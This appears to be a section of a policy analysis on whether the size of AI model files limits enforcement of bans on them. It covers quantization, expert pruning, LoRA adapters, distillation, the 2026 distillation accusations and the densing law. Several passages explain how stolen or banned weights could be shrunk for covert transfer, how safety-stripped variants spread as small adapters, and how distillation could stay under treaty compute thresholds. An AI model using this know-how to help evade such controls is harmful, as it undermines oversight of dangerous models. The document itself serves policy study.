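Compression saves less at lower precision. The table shows results for one large model at each precision. The 8-bit result comes from *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and the 4-bit result comes from *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (Heilper and Singer, 2025).

| Stored precision | Model | Before | After | Saving |
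|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Llama 3.1 405B | 812 GB | 551 GB | 32% |
| 8 bits | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 623 GB | 530 GB | 15% |
| 4 bits | DeepSeek-R1 | 395 GB | about 377 GB | 5% |

The values in the 4-bit model were spread too evenly for Heilper and Singer to compress them usefully. All the savings came from the scaling factors, which take up only a tenth of the file.

*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that when a 4-bit format scales the weights in small groups, as it does in K3 and V4-Flash, the stored file is only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as it needs to be. The paper also calculates that some 4-bit models contain only 0.6 to 1 bit of information per weight, which would leave room for a file several times smaller. That result is for plain 4-bit formats, in which most weights round to the same few values, so it doesn't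 apply to K3 or V4-Flash.

*MINE* (Schätzle and Püschel, 2026) also found 4-bit values "quite uniform", and found no room for lossless compression in some of the formats hobbyists use for heavily compressed models. A 5% saving on K3 would remove 78 gigabytes and shorten a week-long upload by about nine hours.

### Quantization step by step

Quantization, the main lossy method, stores each weight with fewer bits. Suppose we want to store a group of eight 16-bit weights using four bits each. A simple scheme uses 15 of the 16 possible values, the whole numbers from −7 to 7.

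1. Find the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs. In the example below it is 0.70.
2. Divide it by 7 to get the group's scale, 0.10.
3. Divide every weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Store the whole numbers and the scale. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each whole number by the scale to get an approximate weight back.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Restored weight with 2 bits |
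|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −0.34 | −3.4 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.21 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| −0.48 | −4.8 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| 0.28 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 |

With four bits, rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, or 0.05. The eight numbers take 32 bits and the scale perhaps another eight, for a total of 40 bits instead of 128. Larger groups use fewer bits per weight because more weights share each scale, but one unusually large weight then makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. Heilper and Singer describe the same steps for Nvidia's 4-bit format, which uses groups of 16, half the size of K3's.

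The last column shows why quality falls quickly at very low precision. With two bits, the same scheme can use only −1, 0 and 1, so the scale has to be 0.70 and six of the eight weights become zero.

People who compress large models get better results than this by giving more bits to the parts that affect the output most, which they identify by running the model on sample text and measuring each part's effect. The average can then be two bits per parameter even though a few important components keep six, eight or more.

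### How far people have compressed the models of 2026

The publishers of compressed models usually report two measurements. One is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a sample of text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the sample, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position i. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The other measurement is how often the compressed model and the original pick the same next token after the same text.

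The table gives both for K3, from Unsloth, and for V4-Flash, from AtomicChat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*. The two publishers used different tests, so the figures can be compared only within each model.

| Model | File size | Bits per parameter | Perplexity | Same next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, full precision | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 1.46 | 100% |
| | 861 GB | 2.5 | 1.74 | 90% |
| | 711 GB | 2.0 | 2.13 | 84% |
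| | 594 GB | 1.7 | 2.58 | 79% |
| V4-Flash, full precision | 162 GB | 4.6 | 4.53 | 100% |
| | 155 GB | 4.4 | 4.54 | 87% |
| | 118 GB | 3.3 | 4.67 | 85% |
| | 104 GB | 2.9 | 4.88 | 84% |
| | 85 GB | 2.4 | 5.49 | 79% |
| | 70 GB | 2.0 | 6.38 | 75% |

When a compressed model picks a different token from the original, the new token is often no worse. The 155-gigabyte version of V4-Flash leaves the experts, which are 96% of the model, exactly as DeepSeek published them. It picks a different token 13% of the time, yet its perplexity hardly changes. Many of these changes probably occur where two reasonable words were nearly tied. Perplexity is a better guide to damage here. It rises by 8% at 104 gigabytes and by 41% at 70.

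The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo made the best-known small version of V4-Flash, which 42ailab runs on a laptop. 42ailab lists its size as 81 gigabytes, but it uses binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4* gives the size as 86.7 gigabytes, or 2.4 bits per parameter, which is a little over half the 156 gigabytes of DeepSeek's own files. The smaller version is noticeably worse. Unsloth found that it picks the same token as the original 78% of the time and that its perplexity is about a third higher.

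How well a compressed model works also depends on who compressed it. Unsloth tested another publisher's 619-gigabyte version of K3 and measured a perplexity of 55, against 2.58 for its own smaller file. Unsloth has an interest in that comparison, but qtum, an independent uploader, also found in *Kimi K3 GGUF* that Unsloth's smallest version works, with a perplexity of 1.88 against 1.35 for the full model on the same text.

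With enough compression, the model stops working altogether. qtum tried simpler formats that shrank K3 to about 501 gigabytes, or 1.4 bits per parameter. One of them keeps only the sign of each weight and one scale for every 128 weights. Perplexity rose to about 500,000. Picking tokens at random from K3's vocabulary of roughly 160,000 would have given a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is only an indirect measure of ability, and some losses show up mainly in difficult work. Zhang and colleagues collected examples at eight bits, which many people regard as safe. In blind comparisons by users, the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 1277 for coding and the 16-bit version scored 1293. At that gap, users would prefer the 16-bit version about 52% of the time. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost more, falling from 48.8% to 44.3% on a set of reasoning tests. Zhang and colleagues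 were presenting a lossless alternative to quantization, so they had reason to pick cases where quantization did badly. Still, a model at two bits probably loses considerably more than one at eight, especially in long tasks where an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

For premise 4, this means K3 can be shrunk by almost half with a modest loss of performance and by more than 60% with a substantial one, but nobody has shown a usable version at a tenth of the size. Even the 594-gigabyte version takes 2.8 days to send at 20 Mbit/s and is about as much data as an average cable household uploads in ten months. Compression therefore makes K3 easier to pass on, but the transfer still looks unusual. A transfer of V4-Flash could look ordinary, because at 70 to 90 gigabytes the model is less than half the size of Grand Theft Auto VI.

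### The saving that developers have already taken

A few years ago, developers published their models at 16 bits per weight, and people could compress them to about four bits, a quarter of the size, with little loss in quality. K3's published files already include nearly all of that saving, so compressing them to four bits would shrink them only slightly.

Kimi K3 shrinks by a smaller fraction than the first Kimi K2 because Moonshot published it with fewer bits per parameter. The first Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters and took up 1.09 terabytes, or nearly nine bits per parameter. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* describes a 245-gigabyte version, less than a quarter of the original size. Moonshot then released Kimi K2 Thinking in a 4-bit format, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, and did the same with K3. The smallest good version of K3 is 38% of the published size. K3 can be compressed only slightly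 further than K2, to 1.7 bits per parameter rather than 2.0.

Training at low precision may also make a model harder to compress later. Like K3, V4-Flash was trained to work with 4-bit weights. AtomicChat argues that a model trained this way "has no spare precision to give", so compressing it below three bits increases errors faster than in a model trained at 16 bits. This is plausible, since training will have used whatever precision the weights had, but AtomicChat measured only one model.

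GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 use about eight bits per weight, so people can still roughly halve those files without going below the four bits that Moonshot and DeepSeek chose. Developers of closed models don't disclose the precision at which they store their weights. If a stolen copy were at 16 bits, whoever had it could shrink it to about a quarter of its size and still have a good model.

### Removing experts

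Quantization keeps every parameter but stores each one less precisely. People can also shrink a mixture-of-experts model by deleting some of its experts. The router must still have enough good experts to choose from, so this method depends on identifying the experts that contribute least.

K3's router distributes tokens very unevenly among the experts. When qtum ran sample text through the model, the least used expert in one layer received 52 tokens and the most used received 57,948. qtum wanted a version that would fit in a computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, but quantization alone could not shrink the model that far without ruining it. Deleting the 64 least active of the 896 experts in each layer removed another 39 gigabytes and brought the file to 540 gigabytes. Perplexity rose from 1.92 to 1.96, which is well within the margin of error.

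That result is good, but the test was small, covering only about 6,000 tokens of English encyclopedia text. An expert that looks useless on such text may matter for another language or an unusual subject. To rank the experts, qtum used a broader sample, 90% of which was code, English and Chinese, but warns that compression silently makes the model worse at whatever the sample underrepresents.

*REAP the Experts* (2025) ranks experts by multiplying the weight that the router gives each one by the size of its output. Removing a quarter of the experts barely affected creative writing, while removing half lowered accuracy on tasks that require software tools by 5.9% on average. The experiments included models as large as Kimi K2, so the method isn't limited to small ones.

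*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found larger losses in commercial writing tasks. It tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and recommends removing no more than 25% of the experts if the model has to generate text. With 50% removed, scores fell by 22 percentage points for descriptions of internet domains and 25 points for email templates. Much of the damage was to the model's ability to meet exact requirements, such as following a format or producing long structured output, and it didn't show up in average benchmark scores. Averaging similar experts worked worse than deleting some of them.

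Expert removal and quantization can be combined to shrink a model further. Deleting a quarter of the experts from the 594-gigabyte version of K3 would leave a file of roughly 460 gigabytes. This would also reduce the model's quality further, and a model that has already lost most of its precision may lose more quality from deletions than an intact one.

### Is there a minimum size?

A model cannot be compressed below the amount of information it contains without losing some of that information. Two studies have estimated how much information each parameter can hold, which gives a rough idea of that limit.

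Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. Because they generated the facts themselves, they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities holds about 16 bits. They measured how many facts each model learned. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, models of different sizes all stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. With 100 appearances, they stored about one. Reducing the trained weights to eight bits each lost none of this knowledge, but reducing them to four bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

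*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used random strings instead of facts. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorized part of it. As the researchers added strings, the amount each model memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits did not increase how much the model could memorize.

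For K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, two bits each would come to 700 gigabytes, and 3.6 bits each would come to 1,260. Yet the 594-gigabyte version works, though less well than the original. One reason is that both studies filled their models with as much information as they could hold. Many facts may appear only a few times in a real model's training data, leaving some of its capacity unused. Users also don't need everything a model has memorized, and a compressed version can lose a lot of trivia before it loses the ability to write a program.

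Both studies also used models far smaller than K3. The largest that Morris and colleagues trained on text had about 1.5 billion parameters. Neither study rules out that another design or training method could store more or less per parameter. The two studies' estimates make it very unlikely that anyone could fit everything K3 knows into 50 gigabytes, but they don't show how small a file could be and still do what a ban is meant to prevent. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed well beyond ordinary quantization if the recipient can afford to retrain the model.

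### Altered versions of lawful models

A government might allow an open-weight model but ban altered versions, such as ones with the safety training removed. Anyone could then download the original legally, and only the difference between the two versions would have to be shared in secret.

The usual way to produce a small difference is an adapter. Ordinary training changes all the numbers in a large table of weights, W. Training an adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

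W′ = W + BA

If W has 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, it contains 51 million parameters. B might have 7,168 rows and only 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 7,168 columns. Together, B and A contain about 229,000 parameters, less than 0.5% of the number in W.

Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) and used it to adapt GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. A full copy of each adapted version would have taken 350 gigabytes, but the adapter took 35 megabytes, one ten-thousandth as much. At 20 Mbit/s, the adapter would upload in 14 seconds.

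The difference is larger if training has changed every weight. *BitDelta* (Liu et al., 2024) reduced such differences to about one bit per weight, producing files more than ten times smaller than the full models with little loss. An exact record of the changes saves less space. Heilper and Singer compared successive versions of a 6.7-billion-parameter model during its training and could compress the differences at best to 38% of their original size, or about five gigabytes.

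File size therefore does very little to stop altered versions of a lawful model from spreading. People don't always use the smaller file, however. LibreAGI's archive, for example, consists mostly of complete modified models, which are more convenient and will still work if the original disappears from the internet. If the original were banned too, anyone who didn't already have it would need a complete model.

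Small adapters help enforcers in one way, because a hosting platform can inspect 35 megabytes of weights much more easily than a terabyte. But this helps only with files that people upload to the platform, and they can send a file this small through many ordinary messaging apps instead.

An adapter can bring out abilities that the original model already has, but it can't hold much new knowledge. The GPT-3 adapter has about 19 million parameters, so at Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of two bits per parameter, it could store less than five megabytes of facts. An adapter that size couldn't make a much weaker lawful model as capable as K3.

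## Distillation: moving capability into a smaller model

Premise 5 is that no model much smaller than the banned one will soon match its capability. One way to get such a model is distillation, which means training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Unlike a compressed copy of K3, a student distilled from K3 has its own weights and can have a different design. Training it requires K3's output but not its file, so some of K3's capability can spread while the 1.56 terabytes stay on the server.

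### Two forms of distillation

The older form works on probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, it learns only which token actually came next in the text. In distillation, it learns from the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the quantity that this training minimizes:

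L = −τ² Σₐ σₐ(z_T/τ) ln σₐ(z_S/τ)

- a runs over every token in the vocabulary.
- z_T and z_S are the logits of the teacher and the student.
- σₐ(z) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b) turns the logits into the probability of token a.
- τ is the temperature. Values above 1 even out the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more. Busbridge and colleagues got the best students at τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities as they are.

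Suppose the text so far is "She took her" and the teacher gives "dog" a 70% chance of coming next, "cat" 20% and "rabbit" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. With τ = 1, the loss is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or 0.89. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the student matched the teacher exactly. If the next word in the text is "rabbit", ordinary training would push the student toward "rabbit" alone, whereas distillation pushes it toward the teacher's probabilities for all three words.

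Anyone who has the teacher's weights can compute these probabilities, but people who query a closed model usually get only text back. They can use the other form of distillation, which trains the student to predict the teacher's written answers like any other text. Each token gives the student less information this way, but the method works with any model that answers questions. It works best if the answers include the teacher's reasoning.

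A student trained on fixed answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them. Much of the recent research uses this method. It requires access to the teacher throughout training, whereas a file of answers remains usable after access ends.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

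The best-known demonstration dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 samples and trained six smaller models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The table gives the results from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) as the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, MATH-500 has easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

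| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
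| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student is about a twentieth of R1's size. It reached 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% of R1's score on the science and programming tests. The smallest student did well only on the easiest test. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

DeepSeek also tried to reach the same level without a teacher by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the student of the same size scored 72.6% after training on R1's answers alone. However, Alibaba and Meta had already trained the student models on trillions of tokens, and R1's answers probably helped them use what they had already learned at least as much as they added anything new.

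### Results from 2026

R1 and its students are well behind the best models of 2026, but small models can also come close to newer teachers. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student slightly outscored its 30-billion-parameter teacher on a set of six tests, at least four of them from mathematics competitions.

The teacher in *D-Skill* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro, is much larger. The method turns records of the teacher's work into written instructions that the student reads before it starts. This doesn't change the student's weights, so it is not distillation in the strict sense. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) also uses tasks that the teacher completed, storing them as memories for the student. Its test is AppWorld, where a model has to run errands by operating simulated apps.

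| Task | Student | Teacher | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests, mostly competition mathematics | Qwen, 8 billion | Qwen, 30 billion | 76.1% | 73.8% |
| Spreadsheet work | Qwen, 35 billion | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Errands in simulated apps | Qwen, 8 billion | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | 57.1% | 81.6% |
| Errands in simulated apps | Qwen, 8 billion | GPT-5.5, size undisclosed | 58.9% | 91.1% |

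The student outperformed its teacher only when the teacher was also a small model. On the errands, the student scored far below both of its large teachers, and switching from V4-Pro to the much stronger GPT-5.5 raised its score by less than two points.

The spreadsheet result is the most surprising, because the Qwen model scored only 28.0% without the instructions. A document can't add much ability to a model, so Qwen must already have had most of the skill and lacked a good procedure. Written instructions pose a separate problem for an enforcer, because they are far smaller than any model and look like an ordinary manual, though they help only with the kind of task they describe.

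Other gains are smaller. *ActionOPD* (2026) trained Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the decisions of larger models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, and raised their average score on four tool-use tests by 3.3 to 6.9 points. It also shows that the teacher and student models can come from different families and divide text into tokens differently.

### How much data has to move

Distilling R1 into a smaller model involves three sets of data: R1's weights, the text it generates and the weights of the finished student model. The size of the text can only be estimated. On one set of competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. If all 800,000 samples were that long, which is probably an overestimate, the text would total about 7 billion tokens, or 28 gigabytes at four bytes per token.

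| Data | Size | Upload at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| R1, at 8 bits per parameter | 671 GB | 3.1 days |
| 32-billion-parameter student, at 16 bits | 64 GB | 7 hours |
| Training text | up to 28 GB | 3 hours |
| 7-billion-parameter student, at 16 bits | 14 GB | 1.6 hours |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student, at 16 bits | 3 GB | 20 minutes |

An ordinary ZIP file of the samples might be only 10 gigabytes. Quantization would shrink the students further. Of these files, only R1 would look odd on a household connection. An 8-billion-parameter student of K3 would be about 1% of K3's size.

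Someone who receives only the text still has to train a student model, but this takes little computation by the standards of AI developers. By the common approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 7 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^21 operations per pass. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require approval only above 10^22 operations, so several passes would stay below the threshold. The 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored could probably finish one pass in two or three days. Training the original Qwen model took far more computation, but many people already have copies of it.

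The treaty's limits on computation would therefore do little to stop this kind of distillation. To stop it, an authority would have to control the teacher model, the training text, or the finished student model.

### When a student stops gaining

If distillation had no limits, someone could keep making the student smaller. Busbridge and colleagues measured the limits by training teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, to within about 1%:

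L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

where

g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

- L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. Lower is better.
- N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on.
- L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training with the same parameters and tokens.
- The remaining symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

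The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. A larger student or more training text reduces the penalty. A better teacher has a lower loss, but a weak student has more trouble imitating it, so the penalty rises. Beyond some point, the penalty rises by more than the teacher's loss falls, and improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

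The gap also appears in newer work on much more capable models. In *Agent Memory Distillation*, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 49.4% on the errands with GPT-5-mini as its teacher but only 38.1% with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was far better at the task. *SOD* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. One explanation in *Agentic Large Language Models* is that a strong teacher's reasoning can be too long and complex for a small student to absorb.

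Better methods can narrow the capacity gap. *SOD* gives less weight to steps where the teacher's guidance is unreliable, and with that change the larger teacher became the better one. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that had already received more training also benefited from a stronger teacher. Because the gap depends partly on technique, it would be risky to base a ban on it.

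Another limit looks more basic. Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data or computation, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation for a student of a given size. Distillation was more efficient when a teacher already existed and the budget for the student was modest, which is the position of someone with access to a banned model and a few servers. It can bring a small model close to its best performance with less computation, but the experiments give no reason to expect it to exceed what ordinary training can achieve. However, the researchers measured how well models predict web text, and their largest model was hundreds of times smaller than K3.

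### What students keep and what they lose

Mathematical and programming skills transfer well to smaller models, as the models distilled from R1 showed. Problems in these fields have answers that a computer can check, so a developer can discard the teacher model's mistakes before training. The same methods also apply to many problems, and a small model can learn a method without memorizing much.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) suggests that even here students learn less than their scores imply. The gains came from problems the student could already solve given many attempts, and distillation made it more likely to succeed on the first. On school-level word problems, students of every size came close to the teacher when they had several attempts. On the much harder AIME 2026, students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that reasoned before answering reached a tenth of the teacher's score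 or less, and many of their attempts never produced an answer. If the same holds for larger students, distillation can make an ability the small model shows only occasionally dependable, but can't easily create one it lacks.

Rare facts are harder to transfer because a student has less room for them. At the two bits of knowledge per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold at most 2 gigabytes of facts, while K3 could hold 700. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made models of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters by repeatedly cutting down a larger model and retraining the result with the larger model as the teacher. Mistral found that using a different version of the teacher improved the students' mathematics and code but made little difference to their knowledge.

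The loss of factual knowledge matters less if the user gives the student model a search engine or a folder of scientific papers, because it can look up facts it hasn't memorized. It still has to recognize what to search for and whether a source is wrong, and a model with broad knowledge is better at both.

Students probably fall furthest behind their teachers on long independent tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its student 99%. They would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Over 100 steps, with no chance to correct a mistake, the teacher would succeed 90% of the time and the student 37%. Real models correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative, but the errands in simulated apps show a similar gap.

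### Is a student still the banned model?

The student's relevance to a ban depends on whether it keeps the capability that led to the prohibition. A defender of premise 5 could rightly reply that a student scoring 59% where its teacher scores 91% is not the frontier model, but that gap matters more to a company choosing between the two than to the ban.

A student model could defeat a government ban on its teacher if the ban was meant to stop computer break-ins, but leave the ban mostly intact if it was meant to stop biological weapons. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so a less reliable student may be good enough. If it succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, five attempts give it an 83% chance of at least one success, and running a small model five times takes little compute. Failed attempts do give the defenders more chances to notice. Someone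 trying to make a biological weapon can't check each answer so easily. One wrong step might waste months, and the work may depend on the obscure knowledge that students tend to lose.

A ban might also cover every model above some general level of ability. Many student models would then fall below that level and be legal, and the ban would still have served its purpose.

Anthropic thinks distillation preserves dangerous capabilities. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research in which a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, even when the training exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which it says transfers to the distilled model and improves performance at nearly everything. That fits the results for R1's students, which improved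 at several subjects at once. But Anthropic published no scores or student sizes with this claim, and it has a commercial reason to want governments to act against distillation.

Anthropic also warns that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. This is plausible because some of them are separate filters on the company's servers. A student could therefore be less capable than its teacher but more likely to help with an attack.

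A student model is also hard to identify, because its weights don't match any file on a list of banned files. An authority would have to test what the model can do or prove where its training text came from.

### The accusations of 2026

Lawfare reports that in February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of harvesting their technology in coordinated campaigns. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and common way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objected that these companies had violated its terms and regional restrictions. None of the three Chinese companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic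 accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic then wrote to US lawmakers, accusing Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said distillation is widespread in the industry.

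In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks, 3.4 million to Z.ai in 17 days and about 400,000 to the electronics company Xiaomi.

The US government made its own accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation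 attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models.

The claim that distillation took place on a large scale is more convincing than the claim that it was central to Chinese AI. Anthropic can count the requests it receives, though outsiders can't check how it traced them to particular companies. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. The agencies also say that the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek has written that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the final phase of V3's initial training, although the web pages it collected contained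 many answers written by OpenAI's models. That statement doesn't cover later training or other companies' models.

Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and cites Brookings' view that distillation may partly explain how they stay so close with far less computing power. Based on the public evidence, distillation seems to be part of the explanation but not all of it.

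If these accounts are accurate, useful capability can leave a company even when the model's weights do not. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 600 gigabytes of text, as much as a heavily compressed copy of K3. Limiting the data that leaves the servers holding the weights would not stop this, because those servers are supposed to send answers. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from patterns in the requests and the accounts behind them, but the detection came late. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples from R1 equal about half a percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, and Anthropic's own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected.

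The accusations are much weaker evidence that frontier capability fits into a small file. K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained partly on Claude's output, is one of the largest models anyone has published. Moonshot seems to have used distillation to improve a large model rather than to produce a small one. But because Moonshot published K3's weights, anyone with a suitable server can distill K3 into a smaller model using its full output probabilities, and no company can see the requests or cut off access.

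## Algorithmic efficiency: how fast the necessary size falls

Small models would keep improving even without distillation, because developers keep getting more capability from the same number of parameters by finding better training data, training for longer and improving the design. Premise 5, that a much smaller model won't soon match the banned one, therefore also depends on the pace of ordinary research.

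Frontier models have grown larger, while the size needed for a fixed level of capability has fallen. Both trends affect the argument from file size, and people often confuse them.

### Frontier models grow while older capability shrinks

In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest open-weight models, with 405 billion parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, has a trillion, and K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. From Llama 3.1 405B to K3, the parameter count grew about sevenfold in two years, or about 2.6-fold a year.

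Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that frontier models became smaller for a time after GPT-4. Until then, developers had picked the size that reached a given capability with the least training computation. Once they had far more users than expected, the cost of answering queries mattered more, so it was worth training a smaller model on more text. Mixture-of-experts designs have since reduced the need to keep models small. Vladimir_Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, points out that the cost of each token depends mostly on the number of parameters used to process it, so developers can keep adding experts until the model's total size causes other problems.

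The table shows how quickly much smaller models have caught up with older large ones. LMArena ratings come from users who compare two anonymous answers, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests. The scores are from Epoch AI's data on models that run on one gaming graphics card and its comparison of open and closed models.

| Measure | Older, large model | Newer, small model |
|---|---|---|
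| LMArena rating | GPT-4, June 2023, reportedly 1.8 trillion parameters: 1,275 | Gemma 2, June 2024, 27 billion: 1,286 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | o1, December 2024, size undisclosed: 75% | EXAONE 4.0, July 2025, 32 billion: 74% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025, 1 trillion: 145.6 | Qwen 3.5 Flash, February 2026, 35 billion: 144.9 |

In the last row, the parameter count falls 29-fold in less than four months. If that were the general trend, the necessary size would halve every 23 days, which is not believable. K2 Thinking was probably much larger than it had to be for that score, since developers rarely try to make a flagship model as small as possible. The scores are also imprecise, with Epoch's ranges running from about 142 to 152 for K2 Thinking and 141 to 151 for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

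### The densing law

A better estimate needs many models and a common yardstick. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂ / N

N is the model's actual number of parameters, and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

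To find N̂, the researchers trained six reference models with between 5 million and 828 million parameters and fitted a curve for how their errors fall as they get larger. They then used stronger models to fit a second curve that connects errors to test scores. Reading both curves backward converts any model's score into an effective size. They did this for 29 open models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date followed

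ln ρ_max = At + B

with t in days and A about 0.007. Density doubles whenever At grows by ln 2, which takes 0.693 ÷ 0.007, or 99 days. The necessary size would then halve about every 3.3 months. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the law's rate as about 3.5 months, which works out to an 11-fold reduction every year.

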